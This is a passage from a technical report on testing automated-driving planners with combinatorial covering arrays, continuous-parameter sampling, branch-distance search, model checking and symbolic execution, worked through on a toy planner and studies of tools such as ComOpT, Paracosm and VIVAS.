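The usual argument for small *t* comes from records of real failures. Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For example, the count is two for a microwave oven that fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, and a pairwise array that includes those values will find the fault. If no fault in a system needs more than *t* conditions, testing all *t*-way combinations finds as many faults as testing every possible combination. This holds at least for software with a few discrete input values and no dependence on complex sequences of events.

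Their own data were 329 error reports from a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. They compared these with earlier studies of other software:

- Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of these faults, and the most complex needed four conditions.
- In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. None needed more than six.
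- A study of a small database screen found that pairwise tests detected both of its known faults, which is too few to say much.

Later summaries describe the same pattern. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a single value caused about 40% of the web server's failures, that three or fewer values caused almost 90%, and that they had not yet seen a failure that needed seven. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST summary lists six studies in which the most values needed to trigger any failure ranged from four to six. The study of the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS used errors that researchers had planted, while the others used naturally occurring errors.

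The Remote Agent, which planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, is the closest of these systems to an automated driving system, though none of them drives a car. Testing all pairs of its inputs found more than 80% of the flaws that made the planning software produce an incorrect plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. The researchers did not study combinations of three or more inputs, so it is unclear how many conditions it takes to trigger the remaining bugs.

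There is good reason to doubt that the limit of six applies to driving. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combination testing may work less well for real-time software and for software that depends on sequences of events, although it may still suit parts of such systems. A planner is both kinds of software. The stop-sign failure in Apollo, for example, depended on when the system recalculated its route. A model that describes only the starting scene has no parameter for that moment, and raising *t* would not add one.

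The failure records may also understate how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. They contain only failures that somebody noticed and described well enough to analyse, and a failure that needs eight unusual conditions is less likely to be among them. However, Kuhn and colleagues counted doubtful conditions in the browser and server reports as necessary, so some of the highest condition counts may be too high.

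Six is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for ordinary software faults, but it is not an established limit for driving systems. For branch coverage, a tester who can read the code has better evidence than failure statistics, because the planner's conditions show which parameters must take particular values together.

### Does combination coverage predict fault detection?

A tester who cannot run a full array may want to know whether 80% coverage is better than 60%. Qin and colleagues studied this question using eight programs, including the text-search tool grep, the web system Drupal and the Linux kernel. They generated 295,624 sets of tests at random, half of them with a method that makes the tests in a set differ more from one another. They then compared each set's score on various measures with the share of known faults it detected.

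Combination coverage was the best predictor overall, and it worked best at strength 3, where it explained on average about 59% of the variance in fault detection. At strength 2, many test sets covered close to 100% of the pairs and were hard to tell apart. At strength 4 and above, the large number of combinations made the measure less sensitive. The variance explained by 3-way coverage also differed widely between models. It was about 95% for one version of the grep model, but below 10% for two versions of the model for the compression tool gzip.

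These figures probably overstate how much coverage itself matters. The sets had between 2 and 50 tests, and the analysis seems to have compared sets of different sizes. A larger set usually covers more combinations and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if the choice of combinations made no difference. For BusyBox, Drupal and Linux, the researchers also represented each fault by the value combinations that trigger it and counted it as detected when a test contained one of them, which favours a measure that counts combinations. The study supports using 3-way coverage to choose between two pairwise arrays of the same size, but it does not show how many faults a test set with a given coverage percentage will find in a planner.

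### Spreading tests over continuous parameters

Covering arrays need a finite number of values, and the choice of classes can cause tests to miss a branch, as happened with the 25 m threshold. The tool described in *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) builds simulated driving scenarios from short programs. It uses *t*-way coverage for discrete parameters, such as the number of lanes. For continuous ones, such as fog density, it uses a measure called dispersion.

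To calculate dispersion, the tester rescales each continuous parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that each test becomes a point in a square, a cube or its equivalent in more dimensions. Dispersion is the volume of the largest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains no test. If the dispersion is 0.04, any such box that fills more than 4% of the space must contain at least one test. If the planner takes a branch everywhere in a box of that size, at least one test will cover the branch, even if the tester doesn't know the planner's thresholds.

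Random points tend to leave larger parts of a range untested than necessary. Paracosm therefore uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of numbers that keeps filling in the widest untested parts. The list might begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 for one parameter and 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 for a second. In the toy planner's original short class, which runs from 5 to 40 m, the first three numbers for the first parameter give gaps of 22.5, 13.75 and 31.25 m. The first test is below the 25 m threshold, which the fixed value of 35 m missed.

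Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on a neural network that controlled a car as a pedestrian stepped into the road. They varied the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian started to cross, and ran 100 tests with each.

| Result | Random points | Halton sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| Tests with a collision | 7 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
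| Fastest collision | 10.5 m/s | 11.3 m/s |

The Halton tests clearly covered the space more evenly. The evidence that they are better at finding failures is weaker, because a difference between 7 and 10 collisions in 100 tests could easily be chance.

For discrete parameters, Paracosm picks values at random and relies on running enough tests to cover the combinations. By its formula, 37 random tests have at least a 99% probability of containing every pair of values for ten two-valued parameters. A covering array contains every pair in six tests. The random method is easier to program, but when simulations are slow, the extra tests add considerable running time.

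A more serious gap appears when a planner combines discrete and continuous parameters in one condition. Paracosm's formal definition of coverage requires low dispersion separately within each combination of discrete values in the tests. In a study of cruise control, Majumdar and colleagues ran 100 tests across eight such combinations (two numbers of lanes and four car colours). At least one combination must have had 12 tests or fewer, and 12 points always leave an empty box with a volume of at least 1/13 (about 0.077). Their reported dispersion of 0.043 can therefore apply only to all 100 tests together. If a branch needed a two-lane road and a particular range of distances, the tests could miss it even if both scores looked good.

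A tester can combine the methods by using a covering array to choose the classes and a Halton sequence to choose the exact values within each class. ComOpT mostly picks these values at random. The array ensures that at least one test combines a short gap with a wet road, and the sequence varies the length of the short gap from test to test.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failing row does not show which of its values caused the failure. Serra and colleagues note that additional tests can isolate the responsible combination. Suppose the toy planner correctly chooses hard braking when a stopped or slow car is a short distance ahead on a wet road, but then brakes too weakly. In the six-row array, only test 1 (stopped car, short gap, free lane, junction far, wet road) leads to hard braking, so it ends in a collision and the other five tests pass.

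The tester can first rule out some combinations without running more tests. A combination that always causes a collision cannot appear in a passing test. Each of the five values in test 1 also appears in a passing test, so none of them causes the collision on its own. Four of the ten pairs in test 1 also appear in passing tests. The remaining six are short gap with wet road, free lane with distant junction, and the stopped car with each of the other four values. A combination of three or more values could also be the cause.

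The tester then changes one value at a time and keeps the change if the collision still happens:

1. Replace the stopped car with a slow one. The vehicles still collide.
2. Make the left lane occupied. They still collide.
3. Move the junction nearer. They still collide.

Only the short gap and the wet road remain from the original test, and neither causes a collision alone, so the pair is responsible. Three extra simulations were enough to find this. The reasoning assumes that the failure has one cause, that the new values do not cause a failure of their own, and that the simulator gives the same result each time. If a constraint forbids one of the changes, the tester has to change two values together and learns less from the run.

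The answer is also incomplete, because the tester tried only one replacement for the stopped car. If the car ahead had been moving at the ego vehicle's speed, the planner would have followed it without braking hard, and the test would have passed. The full condition is a short gap, a wet road and a car ahead that is slower than the ego vehicle. For a parameter with more than two values, the tester should try every other value before deciding the parameter does not matter.

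## When parameter combinations guarantee that a branch is taken

The six pairwise tests from the previous section contain every pair of values, yet the toy planner overtakes in none of them. The last column below shows the results when the tester swaps the labels "near" and "far" throughout the array.

| Test | Situation | Action | Action after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopped car, short gap, lane free, junction far, road wet | brake hard | brake hard |
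| 2 | stopped car, long gap, lane occupied, junction near, road dry | wait behind | wait for the lane |
| 3 | slow car, short gap, lane free, junction near, road dry | wait behind | overtake |
| 4 | slow car, long gap, lane occupied, junction far, road wet | wait for the lane | wait behind |
| 5 | car at ego speed, short gap, lane occupied, junction far, road dry | follow | follow |
| 6 | car at ego speed, long gap, lane free, junction near, road wet | follow | follow |

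The swapped array also contains every pair, so it is just as valid, but its tests take all five branches instead of four. A detail as minor as the order of the values in the table may determine which array a tester gets.

The same thing happens with real programs. Czerwonka (2013), in *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, generated 100 arrays at each strength from 1 to 5 for four Windows command-line tools. For `attrib`, which sets file attributes, the pairwise (strength-2) arrays covered between 56.5% and 60.1% of the branches. For the text-search tool `findstr`, 24 of the 100 strength-3 arrays covered fewer branches than the worst pairwise array, even though the strength-3 arrays had about five times as many tests.

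### Settings that force a branch

A setting gives one value to each parameter in a group, such as "short gap, wet road". It forces a branch if the planner takes that branch in every valid test that contains the setting. A car ahead driving at ego speed forces the toy planner to follow. A short gap and a wet road do not force hard braking, because the car ahead might be driving at ego speed. Adding a stopped car to that setting does force hard braking.

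The guarantee is that if some setting of at most *t* parameters forces a branch, every covering array of strength *t* takes that branch.

The proof starts with a setting that forces the branch. If it has fewer than *t* parameters, we can extend it to *t* using values from any valid test that contains it. The extended setting still forces the branch, because every test that contains it also contains the original. An array of strength *t* includes every valid setting of any *t* parameters, so at least one of its rows contains the extended setting, and the planner takes the branch in that row.

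Conversely, if no setting of *t* parameters forces the branch, some array of strength *t* never takes it. Each setting of *t* parameters then occurs in at least one valid test that avoids the branch, and collecting one such test for every setting produces this array. The lowest strength needed to guarantee that a branch is taken is therefore the number of parameters in the smallest setting that forces it.

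| Action | Smallest setting that forces it (one example) | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | car at ego speed | 1 |
| Brake hard | slow car, short gap, wet road | 3 |
| Wait behind | slow car, long gap, junction near | 3 |
| Overtake | slow car, long gap, lane free, junction far | 4 |
| Wait for the lane | slow car, long gap, lane occupied, junction far | 4 |

Strength 3 does not guarantee that the overtaking branch is taken. If the tester deletes all 6 overtaking combinations from the full set of 48, the other 42 still contain every triple of values. For example, "slow car, lane free, junction far" still appears with a short gap and a wet road, where the planner brakes hard. A strength-3 array of the minimum size, 15 tests, can also miss overtaking in this way. Any strength-4 array covers all five branches, but the smallest has 24 tests.

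Counting the conditions in each decision would underestimate the strength needed to cover every branch. No decision in the toy planner has more than two conditions, but overtaking needs four parameters because the earlier checks must fail first. In *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019) examined 7,685 expressions from `if` and `while` statements in avionics software. They found that the number of factors per branch had a similar distribution to the number of factors per fault in untested software. This supports using a small *t* for single decisions, but is weaker evidence for doing so when a branch comes at the end of a long chain of decisions.

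Counting every parameter that affects the branch would overestimate the strength needed. Overtaking depends on all five parameters, but the tester can write its condition as two alternatives. Both require a slower car, a free lane and a distant junction, and they differ in whether the fourth requirement is a long gap or a dry road. Each alternative has four parameters, so strength 4 is enough. Kuhn and colleagues do the same with an access rule for adult employees who have first-aid training, an emergency medical certificate or a medical degree. The rule has five attributes but splits into three alternatives with three conditions each, so an array of strength 3 makes every alternative true at least once.

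### When the array is incomplete

Testers who cannot run a complete array can still get a guarantee if they cover enough settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2015), in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*, connected combination coverage to branch coverage through a condition that NIST writes as

*M*ₜ + *B*ₜ > 1.

For any group of *t* parameters, the tester can calculate the share of the group's settings that appear in the tests. *M*ₜ is the lowest such share across all groups. For each branch, the tester can also calculate the share of settings that trigger it, and *B*ₜ is the lowest of these shares across all branches. A setting counts as triggering a branch only if it always leads there, because a setting that only sometimes does so can't guarantee that the branch is taken.

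The guarantee for a single branch follows from counting. Suppose a group of parameters has *N* valid settings, the tests contain a share *M* of them, and a share *B* force the branch. The tests leave out (1 − *M*)*N* settings. If *M* + *B* > 1, this is fewer than the *BN* settings that force the branch, so at least one test contains a forcing setting and takes the branch.

For overtaking, the car ahead, the gap, the lane and the junction have 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 settings. The two that force the branch have a stopped or slow car, a long gap, a free lane and a distant junction. *B* is therefore 2/24, and *M* must be more than 22/24, so the tests must contain at least 23 of the 24 settings. With only 22, the two missing ones could be those that force overtaking. This is a worst-case bound, and tests often take a branch with much lower coverage. Guaranteeing hard braking would require 11 of the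 12 settings of car, gap and road, but the six-row array contains only 6 of them and test 1 still triggers hard braking.

A sum of exactly 1 does not guarantee that a branch is taken. Base-choice testing, a common way of choosing tests, starts from one normal situation and changes one parameter at a time. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues calculate in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that this covers 75% of the pairs of values when every parameter has two values. A condition that needs two particular values together is true in 25% of the settings, so the sum is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. If both values differ from the normal situation, the tests never combine them. For the toy planner, a tester might start with a slow car, a long gap, a free lane, a distant junction and a dry road, then make each of the six possible single changes. These seven tests take every branch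 except hard braking, because no test has both a short gap and a wet road.

The tester also cannot replace *M*ₜ with the overall *t*-way coverage from the previous section, which pools the settings of all groups. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four two-valued parameters, a to d. The four tests, with values in that order, are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. They contain 19 of the 24 pairs of values, or 79%. Suppose a branch needs b = 0 and c = 1, which is one of the four settings of b and c, or 25%. Adding 79% and 25% gives more than 100%, but the program never takes the branch because b and c are equal in every test. The sum should use the coverage of b and c, which is only 50%.

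A complete array has *M*ₜ = 1, so the condition holds whenever *B*ₜ is above zero. *B*ₜ can be zero even when the input model is right, as it is for the toy planner at strength 3, where no setting forces the planner to overtake. NIST therefore goes too far in arguing that *B*ₜ is always above zero if the model is right, and in concluding that a clear shortfall in branch coverage means the model needs revising. Kuhn and colleagues restrict the result to "t-way conditionals", and NIST also lists a higher strength as a remedy for low branch coverage.

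When tests miss branches, the input model is often the first thing to check. Czerwonka's best strength-2 arrays for the file-comparison tool `fc` covered 68.1% of its branches, and no array of strength 3, 4 or 5 covered more. The remaining branches probably depended on something other than the command-line options and files in the model. In an experiment by Bartholomew that Kuhn and colleagues summarise, combination tests at first covered 71% of the branches. Changing the input model raised this to 100% in about four hours, and full MC/DC took 16 hours.

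### Assumptions that can fail

The proofs assume that a setting in the table determines which branch the planner takes. In a simulated drive, this assumption can be false for several reasons.

If the toy planner made ten more checks before overtaking, each on its own two-valued parameter, guaranteeing a test that overtakes would require an array of strength 14. No tester would build that array for a realistic model. If the tester can read the code, using a low-strength array and adding one test for each branch it misses needs fewer tests. For the original planner, the six pairwise tests and one more with a slow car, a long gap, a free lane, a distant junction and a dry road take all five branches, for a total of seven tests instead of the 24 at strength 4.

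In the earlier example with a 25 m threshold and short gaps of 35 m, no setting forces hard braking. If the tester instead picks each short gap at random between 5 and 40 m, the threshold falls inside the value class, and hard braking becomes likely but not guaranteed. An array of strength 3 has at least two tests with a slower car, a short gap and a wet road. The chance that the gap starts below 25 m in at least one of them is about 82% with two such tests, and 99.9% with the eight in the full set.

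Some branches depend on state that builds up during the drive. For example, the toy planner might refuse to overtake for the rest of a drive once it has braked hard. It takes this refusal branch only if a chance to overtake comes after the hard braking. If every test starts a new drive, no array of any strength can cover the branch. Goldstein, Hughes and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Judge a Test by its Cover* that classical combination coverage only applies when inputs form a table with fixed columns and finite lists of values. A drive that can contain any number of encounters does not fit into such a table.

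One solution is to run the rows one after another without resetting the system. In *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker show that the order of the rows then matters. In their example, a program fails if it fills a file and then tries to write more at the end. Six pairwise tests miss the failure in their original order but find it when the third and fourth are swapped. They also prove that a series of tests contains all *t*-way combinations in every order of length *s* exactly when it contains *s* covering arrays of strength *t* in a row. Two arrays of strength 4 in one drive would therefore guarantee that the refusal branch is taken, because the first must include hard braking and the second must include a situation in which the planner would otherwise overtake. That takes at least 48 encounters. Other encounters can come between the hard braking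 and the overtaking situation, so the guarantee would not hold if the planner returned to normal after a minute.

Some branches are taken only if a value changes at a particular moment. A planner might begin to overtake because the left lane is free, check the lane again in every cycle, and abort if another car moves into it. A parameter that keeps the lane either free or occupied for the whole test can never trigger the abort.

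*An Industry Proof-of-Concept Demonstration of MC/DC from Automated Combinatorial Testing* (Bartholomew, 2013) describes the same problem in the control software of a radio. The 2,775 tests found all of the planted defects, of which there were more than 200, and reached 95% MC/DC. One loop was difficult to cover because the program entered it only in certain radio states and the state then had to change inside the loop, but each test set the state only once. Bartholomew replaced the function that reads the state with a test version that returned one value on the first call and another on later calls. For the planner, the equivalent would be separate parameters for the lane at the start and the lane two seconds into the manoeuvre. If the planner checks the lane only at intervals, the exact moment of the change can matter too.

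Perception errors can break the guarantee. In the toy model, a slow car, a long gap, a free lane and a distant junction force overtaking, but they no longer do if low sun makes the perception software report the free lane as occupied. The height of the sun is then a fifth parameter, and a model without it offers no guarantee. NIST attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car, none of which are in the toy model. The software may also detect a car in one run and miss it in an identical one. In that case, no combination of parameter values guarantees that the branch is taken, and repeating the test only makes it more likely that the branch is taken at least once.

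A planner parameter can make a branch unreachable, as with Apollo's creeping stage. If the toy planner compared the starting gap with a hard-braking threshold of 3 m, and every test started with a gap of 5 m or more, *B* would be zero at every strength. The tester has to change the configuration, add the planner parameter as a column of the table, or show that the branch can't be reached in the intended use.

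### Taking every path and choosing the right action

If the tests in an array take all five of the toy planner's branches, they also take all five of its paths. In code with several decisions in a row, tests can take every branch without taking every path. For example, the fragment that sets the target speed halves the speed limit if the gap is short and the road is wet, then reduces the result to at most 30 km/h if the junction is near. Each outcome of these two decisions depends on at most two parameters, so the tests in any pairwise array take all four outcomes. The path with a halved limit and a distant junction depends on three parameters (gap, road surface and junction distance), so a pairwise array can miss it.

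Suppose a programmer has typed `limit * 2` instead of `limit / 2`. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, these four tests contain every pair of values and take every decision outcome:

| Gap | Road | Junction | Correct target speed | Target speed with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | wet | near | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| short | dry | far | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
| long | wet | far | 100 km/h | 100 km/h |
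| long | dry | near | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |

The first test executes the faulty line, but the nearby junction then reduces the speed to 30 km/h and hides the mistake. With a short gap, a wet road and a distant junction, the target speed would be 200 km/h instead of 50. An array of strength 3 always includes that combination.

If a program makes ten decisions in a row, each based on a different two-valued parameter, two tests can cover both outcomes of every decision. Guaranteeing that every path is covered requires strength 10, which means running all 1,024 combinations.

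Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that even full path coverage leaves some input combinations untested. The five example situations in the first table of toy planner actions take every path, but contain only 35 of the 48 pairs of values. None has a nearby junction on a wet road, so all five tests could pass even if the planner waited behind the car ahead at a distance that was safe only on dry roads. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend in *Input Space Coverage Matters* measuring input coverage as well as code coverage. An array of strength 4 would include a test that combines a slow car, a long gap, a nearby junction and a wet road, but the tester would notice the mistake only by checking the distance the vehicle keeps as well as the branch it takes.

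## Turning a combination into a run that reaches the intended branch

A row of a covering array is an abstract scenario. Before a simulator can run it, the tester has to specify exact values, a place on the map, and what the other vehicles do after the first second. The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the run still has the row's values when the planner decides.

### From a row to a drive

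1. Choose a place on the simulator's map that fits the row. For "slow car, short gap, lane free, junction far, road wet", this is a straight road with a second lane in the same direction and no junction within 100 m.
2. Fix an exact value for each class, and give every other road user a starting position, a route and a speed.
3. Check that the drive is physically possible.
4. Run it and log positions, speeds and the planner's decisions in every cycle.
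5. Compare the log with the row and record which branches the planner took.

The check in step 3 covers the other vehicles as well as the ego vehicle. A car told to stop from 50 km/h within 10 m would have to brake at 9.6 m/s², which an ordinary car cannot do on a wet road. Starting positions can also make a collision unavoidable for the ego vehicle. If the wet road allows braking at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 19 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it will hit a stopped car 12 m ahead. The run can still count towards branch coverage, because the planner takes the hard-braking branch, but the collision is not evidence of a fault in the planner.

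Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) automate such checks in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. They reject a scenario unless every automated vehicle starts on the road at a permitted speed, is a safe distance from others in its lane, starts far enough from its goal, and can reach that goal legally. With Apollo, their generator produced at most 29 invalid scenarios out of 490.

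If a row fails the check, the tester should try other exact values and other places before declaring the combination impossible. ComOpT, the tool by Li and colleagues, can accept new constraints during generation to block abstract scenarios that turn out to be unrealisable. Removing a row from a finished array can leave possible pairs of values uncovered. For example, dropping test 1 from the six-row array would lose six pairs. If only one of them was impossible, the tester would need replacement rows to cover the other five.

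For step 5, some planners already report part of the information the tester needs. Apollo, for example, attaches a message to each replanned trajectory with the reason for the change and the object responsible. Cavaleri and colleagues use these messages to identify what the vehicle reacted to, but the messages do not identify every branch in the code.

### When a short gap becomes a long one

Suppose a tester wants the toy planner to brake hard and builds a drive with a slow car ahead, a short gap, an occupied left lane and a distant junction. The road becomes wet 100 m after the ego vehicle's starting point. The planner uses a 25 m threshold for a short gap and classifies any car at least as fast as the ego vehicle as "at ego speed". The car ahead drives at a constant 30 km/h.

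| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Road | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h | 20 m | dry | wait for the lane |
| 2 s | 30 km/h | 14 m | dry | follow |
| 6 s | 23 km/h | 22 m | dry | follow |
| 14 s | 30 km/h | 30 m | wet | follow |

The ego vehicle slows behind the car and then drops back to a comfortable distance. By the time it reaches the wet stretch, the gap is long and the car ahead is no longer slower, so two of the row's values have changed. The planner never brakes hard, even though the tester set every value the branch requires.

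The tester has to control the gap at the moment of the decision, for example by making the car ahead brake sharply when the ego vehicle enters the wet stretch. Starting with a shorter gap would not help, because the ego vehicle would drop back again. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes the general form of this kind of control during a run. At each time step, a test function reads the state of the simulation, such as vehicle positions and speeds, and returns an action, such as the acceleration of another car. The tester can leave the function's parameters fixed or adjust them between or during simulations.

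### ComOpT, from categories to collisions

ComOpT carries out the whole sequence automatically. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three categories: weather (sunny, rainy, cloudy), road (straight, T-shaped junction) and the ego vehicle's action (drive straight, turn left, make a U-turn). A constraint rules out a left turn on a straight road, which leaves 20 pairs of values to cover. A first abstract scenario of driving straight on a straight road in sunny weather covers three pairs. ComOpT then uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can handle yes/no choices, to find the scenario that covers the most new pairs. A U-turn at a T-junction in the rain covers three more.

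Next, ComOpT searches the map for a place that matches the combination. Ordinary map formats do not label junctions by shape, so the tool counts the roads that meet at each junction and measures the angles between them. At one junction the angles are 181.7, 90.1 and 88.2 degrees, close to the 180, 90 and 90 of an ideal T. A Y-junction would have three angles of about 120 degrees. For a left turn, ComOpT puts the ego vehicle on one of the roads and its destination on the road to its left, then assigns paths to the other vehicles and pedestrians and sets the traffic lights.

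It splits a longer route into single junctions and road segments and tests each one separately. This keeps the search for places simple but excludes branches that depend on what the planner did at an earlier junction.

After the first run, ComOpT varies the scenario by adding a vehicle:

1. It summarises the ego vehicle's drive as a sequence of actions, such as following the lane, changing to the right lane and following that lane.
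2. It picks a point on the ego vehicle's track, such as the place where the vehicle's centre crossed the lane boundary, and aims a new car at it. If the ego vehicle got there after 6 seconds and the new car drives at 10 m/s, the new car starts about 60 m away.
3. It runs the new scenario. If the new car arrives much earlier than the ego vehicle, ComOpT moves its starting point further back, and if it arrives much later, closer. Ideally, the car arrives just before the ego vehicle.
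4. It stops at a collision or when the budget of simulations runs out. If the ego vehicle responds with a new sequence of actions, ComOpT adds points from the new drive to its list of targets.

With the added cars, the total number of vehicles stays within the abstract scenario's traffic class. If "mild" traffic means three to six vehicles, a scenario with four can receive up to two more.

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator on a map of part of San Francisco. They generated 15 abstract scenarios and turned each into three concrete ones. They use "safety-critical" to mean a collision or a near miss. The other problems include harsh braking, leaving the route and ignoring traffic signals.

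| Scenarios | Total | With any problem | Safety-critical | With other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding vehicles | 45 | 39 | 5 | 39 |
| After adding vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 | 225 |

The safety-critical share rose from 11% to 48%, so adjusting exact values matters a great deal once the combination is fixed. However, the 273 scenarios are variants of a few originals, so they do not represent 130 different faults. Some problems came from the test setup, because the simulator's map and Apollo's map differed in places. Others were Apollo's, such as failing at simple right turns because it had not changed lanes first.

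Li and colleagues did not measure branch coverage. A new sequence of actions usually means that the planner took a new decision path, but a new path does not always produce a new sequence. For example, "wait behind" and "wait for the lane" would both appear as lane following. The map also limits which branches a test can reach. The roads on the map they used have no dashed centre lines, so Apollo is not allowed to overtake by borrowing the oncoming lane and would not do so at any speeds or distances.

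### Searching by branch distance

ComOpT's search aims at a collision point. A tester can aim a similar search at a branch by measuring how far each run was from taking it. Software testers call this measure branch distance. It is zero if a condition has the required outcome, and otherwise depends on the form of the condition:

| Required condition | Distance *d* if it is false |
|---|---|
| *a* < *b* | *a* − *b* + *K* |
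| a yes/no condition | *K* |
| *A* and *B* | *d*(*A*) + *d*(*B*) |
| *A* or *B* | the smaller of *d*(*A*) and *d*(*B*) |

*K* is a positive constant, here 1, so that a false condition never has distance zero. A planner also has to reach the condition in the first place, and it gets a new chance in every cycle. For a drive with scenario values *x*, the quantity to minimise is therefore

*F*(*x*) = minₜ [ *A*ₜ(*x*) + *d*ₜ(*x*) / (*d*ₜ(*x*) + 1) ].

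In cycle *t*, *A*ₜ is the number of checks between the point where the planner left the path to the target and the target's own check, and *d*ₜ is the distance at the check where it left. If the target is overtaking and the toy planner decides to follow, it leaves the path three checks too early, so *A*ₜ is 3. The fraction is always below 1, so passing another check improves the score more than getting closer at the current one.

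Suppose the intended branch is hard braking on a road that is wet throughout, and the ego vehicle approaches a slow car with a smallest gap of 31 m. Then *d* is 31 − 25 + 1 = 7 and *F* is 0.88. If the car ahead brakes gently, the smallest gap might be 28 m and *F* 0.80. Firmer braking might reduce the gap to 26 m and *F* to 0.67, and still firmer braking might reduce the gap to 24 m, which triggers the branch. A search can get there by repeatedly changing the lead car's braking in the direction that lowers *F*. SafePlanner instead uses a genetic search, which combines and mutates the best scenarios found so far.

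The tester needs access to the planner's code to log the conditions in each cycle, but does not need a model of how the vehicle moves. The method works badly when *F* stays flat. In the drive with the wet stretch, the first cycle already scores 0.5, because the gap is short and only the yes/no condition about the road is false. At 14 seconds, on the wet stretch, both cars drive at 30 km/h, so the planner exits at the first check and the cycle scores 1.5 whatever the gap. If the car ahead brakes gently there, it becomes slower than the ego vehicle and the planner reaches the hard-braking check. With a gap of 28 m, that cycle scores 0.80, which is still worse than 0.5, so *F* stays flat until a run suddenly takes the branch. The tester can fix this by scoring only the cycles on the wet stretch. Yes/no conditions such as "left lane is free" give the search equally little guidance. The search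 can also be slow, since 100 runs at three minutes per simulation take five hours.

### Generating scenarios with a model checker

A model checker is a program that examines the possible behaviours of a formal model to see whether any of them violates a stated property. VIVAS, a test framework first developed for space systems, uses one to plan scenarios. Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied it to a three-lane motorway with the ego vehicle in the middle lane and two other cars. Their model advances in steps of one second and places each car in one of eight cells around the ego vehicle. To obtain a scenario in which the cars move from arrangement *A* to arrangement *B*, they state that this never happens:

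¬F(*A* ∧ X F *B*).

F means "at some point" and X means "in the next step". The model checker searches for a counterexample, which is a step-by-step plan for the two cars.

With two cars and two moments, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible scenarios. Goyal and colleagues chose 144 of them, and the model checker found a plan for all 144, in less than ten seconds on average. They ran each plan in the CARLA simulator from three starting positions, with a neural network called Interfuser driving the ego vehicle. A run matched its scenario if the cars passed through both arrangements during the simulation. They counted only collisions in which the ego vehicle hit a car in front.

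| Other cars start | Runs that matched | Runs with a collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m ahead | 68 of 144 | 3 | 2 |
| level with the ego vehicle | 73 of 144 | 17 | 4 |
| 3.5 m behind | 45 of 144 | 54 | 19 |
| Scenarios with at least one such run | 81 of 144 | 61 | 25 |

In the simulator, 63 of the 144 scenarios never happened, although the model checker had shown that all of them were possible in the model. The model's ego vehicle held a constant 5 m/s, while Interfuser's speed varied by up to 1 m/s either way. Over 15 seconds, that difference can put the ego vehicle 15 m from its planned position, and the cells ahead and behind are only 20 m long. The other cars drove fixed distances along the road regardless of where the ego vehicle was. Goyal and colleagues would have preferred to tie their movements to the ego vehicle's position, but CARLA's scenario tool had no building block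 for this. The model also limited acceleration to 5.6 m/s², while some simulated cars reached 12 m/s².

Of the 74 runs with a collision, 49 did not match the intended scenario. These failures are still useful, but they do not count as tests of the situations the plan was meant to create, so testers should compare each run with its row.

Interfuser has no readable decision branches, so the targets in this study were arrangements of traffic. To target a branch, a tester would add the planner's conditions to the model and have the model checker test the claim that the planner never takes that branch. This requires much more knowledge than a branch-distance search, because the model has to reproduce the planner's logic and the vehicle's reactions closely enough for the plan to work in the simulator. But the model checker can sometimes prove that no plan exists, although the proof applies to the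 real planner only as far as the model is accurate.

### Solving path conditions

Symbolic execution starts from the planner's source code. It treats inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions that must hold along a path. For the toy planner's overtaking path, the result is:

```
car_speed < ego_speed
and (gap >= 25 or road is dry)
and junction_distance > 100
and left_lane is free
```

A constraint solver then finds values that satisfy the path condition, such as a car at 30 km/h, a gap of 25 m, a dry road, a junction 101 m away and a free lane. It may return values right at a threshold, where a small perception error changes which branch the system takes, so the tester should add a margin. If a path condition has no solution, the path is unreachable, as with the 3 m threshold and starting gaps of at least 5 m in the previous section.

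The solution describes the planner's inputs at the moment of decision, but the tester still has to find a drive that produces them. This is easy as long as no vehicle reacts to another. At 50 km/h behind a car at 30 km/h, the ego vehicle closes the gap by 5.6 m every second. To be less than 25 m behind after three seconds, it must start less than 41.7 m behind. Once the planner slows the vehicle down, the solver needs equations for the controller and the vehicle as well. The number of paths grows with every planning cycle, and 30 cycles of the toy planner allow about 10²¹ sequences of branches. Symbolic execution is also hard to apply to code that calls numerical optimisers or neural networks, because the conditions become too complicated to solve.

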